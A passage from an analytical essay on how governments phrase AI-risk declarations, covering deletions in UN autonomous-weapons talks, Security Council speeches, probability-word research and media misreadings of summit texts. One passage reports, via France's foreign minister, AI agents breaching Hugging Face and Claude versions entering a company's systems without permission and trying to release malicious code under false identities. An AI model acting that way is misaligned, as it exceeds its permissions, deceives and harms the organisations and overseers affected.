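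Objectors can also decline to sign, which frees the remaining governments to write plainly. Much of the information about governments' positions is then in the list of signatories rather than the wording. The Paris Declaration of 2026 includes "loss of control", and the United States and China did not sign it. But an absence is hard to interpret, because a government may also refuse to sign a text it finds too weak. When the United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign in Paris in 2025, one of Britain's complaints was that the statement did not deal adequately with national security. A host who badly wants a particular country's signature will also soften the text to get it, which in effect gives that country a veto.

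### Deletions in the autonomous weapons talks

Outsiders learn much more when they can see who removed what. In early September 2026, hundreds of diplomats met in Geneva to work on a draft UN agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Washington Post reported on the talks using three sources and documents it had reviewed, and NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises that report.

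Over roughly 15 hours, in a closed session with the cameras off, American and Russian diplomats reportedly had several provisions removed:

- requirements that the systems function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
- a clause that obliged users to take ethical considerations into account
- a requirement that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

The deleted text mostly set out duties rather than describing a danger, so removing it weakened a promise, as India's coal amendment did in Glasgow, but did not create a euphemism. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the result could be that machines "make life‑and‑death decisions without human control". She may be right about the consequences, but the deletion alone does not show that the two governments want such machines.

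The deletion of "reliable" shows that the United States resisted an international obligation, but it is weak evidence of whether the country saw a danger. The US Defense Department adopted reliability as one of its AI principles in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, and no army wants weapons that fail at random. The Americans therefore probably did not object to reliability itself. More likely, they did not want other governments or an international body to judge whether American weapons were reliable enough. They may also have thought the word too vague to apply to systems that learn from data.

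Russia took a similar position, at least in public. Later that month, its deputy representative told the Security Council that reducing AI's risks meant first of all ensuring human control over what AI does, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He added that states should decide on such controls at the national level. That view is compatible with striking out an international rule that humans must check targets, though Russia's conduct in Ukraine gives reason to doubt its commitment to human control.

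We can infer even less from the deletions about the other delegations. The Americans and Russians had about ten lawyers each, nearly twice the presence of other delegations, and the changes came so fast that smaller delegations could hardly keep up. Some delegations that let a deletion pass may not have noticed it until afterwards. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the coalition Stop Killer Robots, said that the "vast majority of states" wanted to move towards a binding treaty. She campaigns for one, but her description fits the model, in which a few determined parties can decide the wording for everybody.

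Governments agreed in Geneva on November 21, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

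Leaving that question open looks like constructive ambiguity. States that want a treaty can regard the decision as the start of one, and Washington can regard it as the start of something voluntary. Someone who read only the November decision would learn that the governments had not agreed on legal force, but not that two of them had fought over whether a person must check a target before a machine attacks it. The experts could still propose the deleted requirements again.

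### Explanations of position

At the 1992 Earth Summit, the United States used an explanation of position to make clear how it read a phrase it had agreed to. It accepted Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, which gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the environment, but stated on the record that it did not accept any interpretation implying international obligations or liabilities for itself.

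In an equivalent statement on the Bletchley declaration, one government might have written, "We understand 'unintended issues of control' to include systems that people cannot shut down." Another might have written, "We understand the phrase to refer to technical faults in products already on the market." Readers would learn more from either sentence than from a close reading of the declaration's adjectives. No government seems to have published an explanation of position that interprets a phrase of this kind. Summits usually have no set time for such statements, and ministers have little reason to reopen a text they have just agreed.

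Even if more of these statements existed, most would come from delegations that found a phrase too strong rather than too weak, because governments mainly use them to limit what they have accepted.

The next best evidence is a government's later account of a text, such as the European Commission's reading of the Bletchley phrase in its press release on the code of practice. These accounts come from one party after negotiations have ended, and may reflect what that party wishes the others had agreed to.

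### Speaking alone at the Security Council

Statements that governments make on their own are also revealing, because no other government has to agree to the wording. In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September is even more useful, because several governments addressed the same danger on the same day. It was a briefing, so they did not have to negotiate a common description of that danger.

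The invited speakers were blunt. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, named three threats, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives as "catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems". The text of his speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, adds that the leading companies themselves admit that their products pose "catastrophic risks". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if managed poorly. Every delegation in the chamber therefore heard the plain terms before or around the time it spoke.

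| Government | Speaking alone on 23 September 2026 | Joint texts it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| France | compared AI with a murderous film computer and the first atomic weapons | Paris 2025, without "catastrophic"; Paris 2026, with "loss of control" |
| United States | rejected a pause and new global governance | Bletchley, with "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; New Delhi, with "security aspects" |
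| China | referred to "endogenous and derivative risks" and to misuse | Bletchley, Paris 2025 and New Delhi |

France had called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. He compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age. He said countries now had to regulate AI to benefit from it and "avoid the worst". Barrot explained his reasons a month later in an essay, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). He cited the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face and a separate case in which versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. He wrote that models acting outside their designers' limits are "une menace bien réelle" (a very real threat), and that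 it would be naive to think governments know about every incident.

The record suggests that the French government came to fear catastrophic AI risk after its 2025 summit statement, so the statement's soft wording was probably not a euphemism. In February 2025 the official in charge of the summit regarded catastrophic risk as science fiction. That September, at an earlier Council debate on AI, France's delegate called the technology "the major technological revolution of our century", according to the United Nations, and insisted that it must serve peace. In December France joined the mild four-country statement. France's language became much graver after the incidents of July 2026.

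According to Borenstein and Peltz, the American speaker, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, argued that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global governance around it. He did not claim that AI was harmless. Two days later the United States agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, which would be pointless if it expected no serious ones. The administration seems to object mainly to what other governments might demand once everyone has accepted a grave description of the risk. This motive doesn't fit the usual argument, because a government that has it may believe in the danger and still not want the plain term in a text, however many signatures are at stake.

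China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with the "endogenous and derivative risks" of AI (内生和衍生风险). He wanted firm action against terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs that misuse it. He said that humans must always keep the final decision in military uses. The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, does not appear in Xinhua's summary of the speech, though he may have used it in the speech itself.

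"Endogenous" risks come from the technology itself. The expression is less evasive to a Chinese official than it looks in English. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, uses almost the same words to classify risks and lists preventing loss of control (防范失控) among its principles. Fu was probably using its vocabulary. An informed listener could have understood the danger he meant, but most people in the chamber would have heard only bureaucratic jargon.

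No other government could veto Fu's words, so the need for consensus can't explain why they were mild. He was no blunter in November, when he told the Council that AI and unmanned systems could become "drivers of conflict escalation", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In the same speech he objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to technological barriers. These objections suggest a practical reason for caution, since describing advanced AI as a threat to humanity would give Washington an argument for restricting chip exports. Beijing does not seem to fear international rules as such, since it is "not opposed to international oversight" within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

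The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of caution in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one party knows how things stand and describes them to another, who then acts. If the two want somewhat different actions, the speaker can credibly convey only broad categories, which get broader as their interests diverge. A government that privately thinks loss of control is likely but wants lighter rules than its neighbours is in roughly this position, so it may prefer a vague word like "challenges" even in a speech that nobody else has to approve. A government's own statements are better evidence of its beliefs than joint ones, but they may not fully reveal what it believes.

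Britain's view was the easiest to infer. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the AI executives were warning "in stark terms" that governments could not leave it to companies to prevent disaster, and that "they are right". He was endorsing, on his government's behalf, far graver language than any joint declaration on AI had used. Because Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, his statement supports the view that the host, at least, had accepted the phrase "issues of control" to win signatures. This support is limited because the government had changed in 2024 and the incidents of 2026 had made the danger more obvious.

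Changes of government matter for the United States as well. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, notes that all 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, which committed them to more cooperation on AI. The Biden administration accepted it for the United States. Comparing the Compact with Kratsios's speech therefore shows the effect of an election, and very little about what the Compact's mild wording meant to the people who agreed to it.

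Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked, thought that plain language could also mislead. He warned the Council against science-fiction imagery and descriptions that make AI sound human, because they frighten people and should not drive decisions. Barrot's reference to HAL was the sort of thing he meant. A delegate who shares Delangue's view might prefer "unintended behaviour" to "rogue AI" because he thinks it is more accurate.

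### "Three existential threats"

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used graver words than most governments. On 16 September 2026 he told reporters the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) adds that he devoted nearly half of his remarks to AI. He said the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety" and that voluntary pauses would not work if only a few countries observed them. Six days later he urged leaders to regulate AI in a speech to the General Assembly, which *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) describes as his final address to that body.

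Two years earlier, in the Pact for the Future, the governments Guterres was addressing had written of "catastrophic and existential risks" without connecting them to AI, but he made that connection. As head of the UN's secretariat, he did not need its members to approve his remarks, and because he was about to leave office, he had less reason than usual to worry about offending them. His words show that the phrase could be used at the UN and that a senior diplomat considered it fair, but not that the governments had been thinking it when they adopted the Pact.

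He also used "existential" more loosely than a specialist would. Deepening inequality causes great suffering, but it would not by itself make humanity extinct, so the word can hardly mean extinction for all three items on his list. "Runaway" is more telling. It describes a system that people cannot stop, and is much plainer than Bletchley's "issues of control".

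## How outside readers interpret these phrases

Most people who heard about Guterres's warning or any of these declarations did so through a headline, a campaign group's post or somebody's summary. They can work out what the signatories meant only if the signatories all meant the same thing. In 1951, an American intelligence officer discovered how easily a committee can agree on a phrase when its members mean different things by it.

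### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies estimated that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had also assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

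The second discovery shook him more than the first. The board members had worked on the sentence together and still had not understood one another. The result looked like constructive ambiguity, but nobody had planned it.

Kent drew up a table that tied a few expressions to odds, so that "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points. He also wanted to ban adjectives before "possible" or "possibility", because a word like "serious" can make a bare possibility sound likely. "Serious risks" in a declaration has much the same problem, since "serious" can describe how bad the harm would be or how probable it is.

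Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought a fixed vocabulary was hopeless. He conceded that their one good argument was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that precise wording is lost on them. In a companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

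### Experiments with probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, later adopted a table like Kent's. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Researchers can therefore compare the probabilities readers assign to these terms with the ones the IPCC intended.

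Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested how 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community interpreted the IPCC's probability words. The volunteers read 13 sentences, mostly from an IPCC report, and used a slider to show what probability they thought the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table defining them. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each word, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

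A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When the sentence gave no numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the IPCC's upper limit of 10%. Printing a range beside the words lowered the median to 17%, still above that limit, and reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41% across the terms.

The same researchers and a colleague then ran a larger study in 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Budescu (2016) writes in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that people in every sample interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than intended. When the numerical range appeared next to the word, readers' interpretations were closer to the intended meaning and differed less between languages.

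In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on 924 people, mostly Australians, using sentences from US intelligence reports. They scored how much the range each reader gave for a phrase overlapped with the official range. If the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, so the score is 53%.

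| Study | Readers | Match without a range in the sentence | Match with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, Illinois | 223 | 47% | 59% |
| Budescu, 17 languages | almost 11,000 | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, intelligence reports | 924 | 32% | 66% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers scored the match differently. But in all three studies, putting a range in the sentence helped much more than keeping a table somewhere else. In the 17-language study, readers opened the link to the table only about one time in eight, according to Wintle and colleagues. If governments ever agree on what "severe" means, most readers would probably skip a definition in an annex too.

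Professionals also disagree about what these words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, found that 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One of them took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche.

Writers may not notice the problem. Kent's board raised no objection to "serious possibility". N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had "raised any serious objection".

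### From "likely" to "potential" and "catastrophic"

Negotiators on AI usually write "potential", "possible" or "may" rather than "likely", and these words are even harder to interpret. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports from earlier research that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. That average combines people who take the word to mean almost zero with others who take it to mean nearly 50%.

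*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested how 19 AI language models interpret probability words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but on average gave "possible" 51%, against about 37% for people. Someone who asks a chatbot how worried the governments were may therefore get a slightly more alarming answer than a human reader would take from the words. However, the study tested single words, and a model given the whole declaration might do better.

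How people read a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Communicating Environmental Risks* reports three studies in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it referred to a severe event. People also tend to read a phrase as a lower probability when the event is rare. An AI catastrophe would be both severe and unprecedented, so the first effect would raise readers' estimates and the second would lower them, and it isn't clear which would be stronger.

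*Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed much further than British readers from the official meanings of the IPCC's terms, and varied more among themselves. In eight experiments with 4,150 people, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that readers infer less scientific agreement from "unlikely" than from a positive phrase such as "a small probability" (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). A government that calls loss of control "unlikely" may therefore lead the public to think that scientists are divided, even if they all agree that the chance is small.

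All of these experiments test words for likelihood, while the disputed words at summits are mostly about severity or cause. The nearest evidence on severity comes from weather warnings. Taylor, Summers and Jenkins (2025), in *Describing likelihood and impact in impact-based forecasts*, asked more than 1,500 people in England to rate descriptions of impact from 0, "not serious at all", to 100, "very serious". "Catastrophic" and "extreme" were rated highest, but both averaged below 75, and people's ratings differed widely. If people read AI texts in the same way, the step from "serious" to "catastrophic" that negotiators bargain over may look small to the public. People may also have learned to discount the word after forecasts of storms that did little damage.

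No published experiment seems to have tested how readers understand an AI declaration. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. It measured what they thought of the danger before and after the talk, but not how they understood a text. Researchers could run a suitable experiment cheaply by showing half of the participants the October draft of the Bletchley sentence on control and the other half the final version. They could then ask which events the sentence covers, from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can switch off.

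Researchers who tested how outside readers interpret "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration would have trouble scoring the answers. The IPCC published numerical ranges for its probability terms, but the 29 parties at Bletchley never agreed on what "catastrophic" meant, so a reader's interpretation may match one signatory's meaning and not another's. Readers can still misread the text itself. Too few cases have been documented to show how common each kind of mistake is.

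### Reading too much in

When the New Delhi declaration came out in February 2026, Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), apparently a story from the news agency AFP, said it struck "a cautious tone on AI safety risks", from misinformation and surveillance to the creation of "devastating new pathogens". The story then quoted the sentence in which governments call it important to understand "the potential security aspects". The declaration does not mention pathogens or use the word "risk".

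"Cautious" could mean "guarded", in which case the reporter meant that the governments had little to say about these dangers, but most readers would probably take it to mean that the governments had given a warning. The reporter may have wanted an example, because "security aspects" means almost nothing without one. Readers supply their own examples for umbrella terms like this, choosing whatever danger they have heard about most recently.

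The "red lines" in the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* can be traced to a quotation from Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI evaluation group METR, which is the only place the expression occurs in the article itself. Commenting on the companies' commitments, she said it was "vital to get international agreement" on red lines. The headline presented the agreement she wanted as something 27 countries were about to do. The article also quotes Michelle Donelan, then the UK's digital secretary, who distinguished the companies' plan from the countries' plan. She said the companies' thresholds were levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while the countries' thresholds were the points "where risks become severe".

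Campaigners have a motive to find their own vocabulary in what leaders say. Aguirre titled his September 2026 statement "World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race". That may be a fair summary of the week's speeches, but the joint appeal that Finland and Norway launched that week has "frontier AI models" in its title, and a leader could sign it without believing that superintelligence is near. Aguirre welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but did not treat the week as a victory, adding that the situation needed "practical solutions".

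Readers can also infer too much from a signature. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on a forum popular with people who worry about catastrophic AI risk, was relieved that Australia had signed. Its delegate, the minister Ed Husic, had dismissed concerns about catastrophic risk in a newspaper article that June. In August an adviser to his department had compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Another commenter thought that Australia's AI safety community had helped to change the mood. It may have, but the government could have signed without changing its mind, because the text committed it to very little. The signature shows that Australia would accept the words "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which was still more than the minister's article would have led readers to expect.

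### Reading too little in

That forum post graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it stops short of "mentioning or directly alluding to AI takeover". As a description of the words, this is careful and hard to fault. But the phrase about "issues of control" had replaced a passage, quoted by Bloomberg two weeks earlier, about AI systems that try to increase their own influence. Anyone who compared the two could see that at least some negotiators had been thinking of something close to a takeover. Even a careful reader is likely to miss this if they have only the final text.

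In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, Meyer (2023) quoted the declaration's words "catastrophic" and "alignment with human intent", but omitted "issues of control", which comes just before the second phrase. Without those words, alignment sounds like a research topic. He took the declaration's list of concerns such as privacy and bias as recognition of AI's immediate effects, and contrasted them with "more arcane fears" about a rogue AI. People who read only his newsletter would have learned that governments feared a catastrophe, but would have seen little sign that they had mentioned control. He was right about the limits of the text, which he attributed to a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals".

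Two other readers focused on the "particularly strong responsibility" of developers. The blogger Ben Werdmuller called the paragraph containing this phrase his takeaway when he shared the UK government's text on the day it came out. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, singled out the same words and also saw an international consensus that frontier systems could cause catastrophic harm "if safety is not made a priority".

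He added that last condition himself. The governments wrote that there "is potential" for such harm, with no "if", so his reading is milder than the text. He also overstated the text by attributing the belief to the governments, which may accept a sentence by consensus without sharing the belief it expresses. His reading shows that an expert on these risks can both understate and overstate the same paragraph.

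### Old words as news

On 17 November 2026, AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reported remarks by Chen Xu, who chaired that year's senior officials' meetings at APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. He said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI and were focused on safe deployment and responsible application. Governments had used "safe" and "responsible" in AI texts for years, so the headline gave readers almost no information. It would have been more useful to know whether anything had changed and what the members had agreed to do. "Safe" may also have been translated from a Chinese word that can equally mean "secure".

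Familiar phrasing can hide important changes. The Khaleej Times headline on the New Delhi declaration quoted "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", which resembles the older formula but drops "safe". A reader who had not memorised the older wording could read both the headline and the declaration without noticing the change.

Summaries can even restore the word "safe" where the text omits it. A day before the declaration came out, MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) reported from a draft that countries would cooperate on ensuring that AI is "safe and trustworthy". Both the draft that EU governments had received ten days earlier and the final text used "secure" instead of "safe". The summariser was probably just describing the subject of such texts in ordinary English, but a lawyer or official who relied on the summary would have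 believed that the older commitment to safety remained.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the text "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Khaleej Times. She argued that the American signature, after the refusal in Paris a year before, showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. She is right to treat the signature as evidence about the agenda, since a text that wins over the most reluctant government has usually become easier to accept. Her claim about industry approval needs more evidence, because a signature doesn't show who influenced the signatory.

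### Five checks on a new sentence

A reader can avoid most of these mistakes with a few minutes' work:

1. Find the earlier wording, and mark what has changed.
2. Find the verb, and ask what the signatories themselves do.
3. Find the cause of the harm, if the sentence gives one.
4. Find the severity word, and check that it really describes severity.
5. Look at who signed, and who did not.

In the opening of the Paris text of November 2026, for example, the signatories write that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", and that "their opportunities and risks are therefore inherently global". This is one document, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for two or three agreements because the Government of the Netherlands published it as a "declaration" and the Élysée as a "call", while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on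 Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) uses both words.

Most of the idea dates from three years ago, when governments wrote in the Bletchley Declaration that many of AI's risks "are inherently international in nature", and so "best addressed through international cooperation". The Paris signatories dropped "many", narrowed "AI" to frontier models, added "opportunities" and changed "international" to "global". They replaced the conclusion about cooperation with a reason, that the models cross borders, but made a similar point three sentences later, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

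The signatories use the verb "are", so they assert something without hedging but don't commit to doing anything. The sentence also doesn't identify a cause of harm. Its reference to crossing borders explains how a danger could spread, but not whether it starts with a criminal, a design error or a misaligned model.

"Global" is the word most likely to mislead. Here it describes reach, but readers may take it to mean severity, partly because "global catastrophic risks" is a common phrase. A hurried editor could turn the sentence into a warning of a global AI threat. The signatories apply the word to opportunities as well as risks, and a minor fault in a model used in 100 countries would be a global risk in this sense.

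Nine governments and nine companies signed, but the United States and China did not. Five of the governments (Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) had already accepted the Bletchley sentence. The United States and China had accepted it too, so it is unlikely to be why they didn't sign. The later clause on "loss of control" is a more likely reason, and a reader who stopped at the opening paragraphs would miss it.
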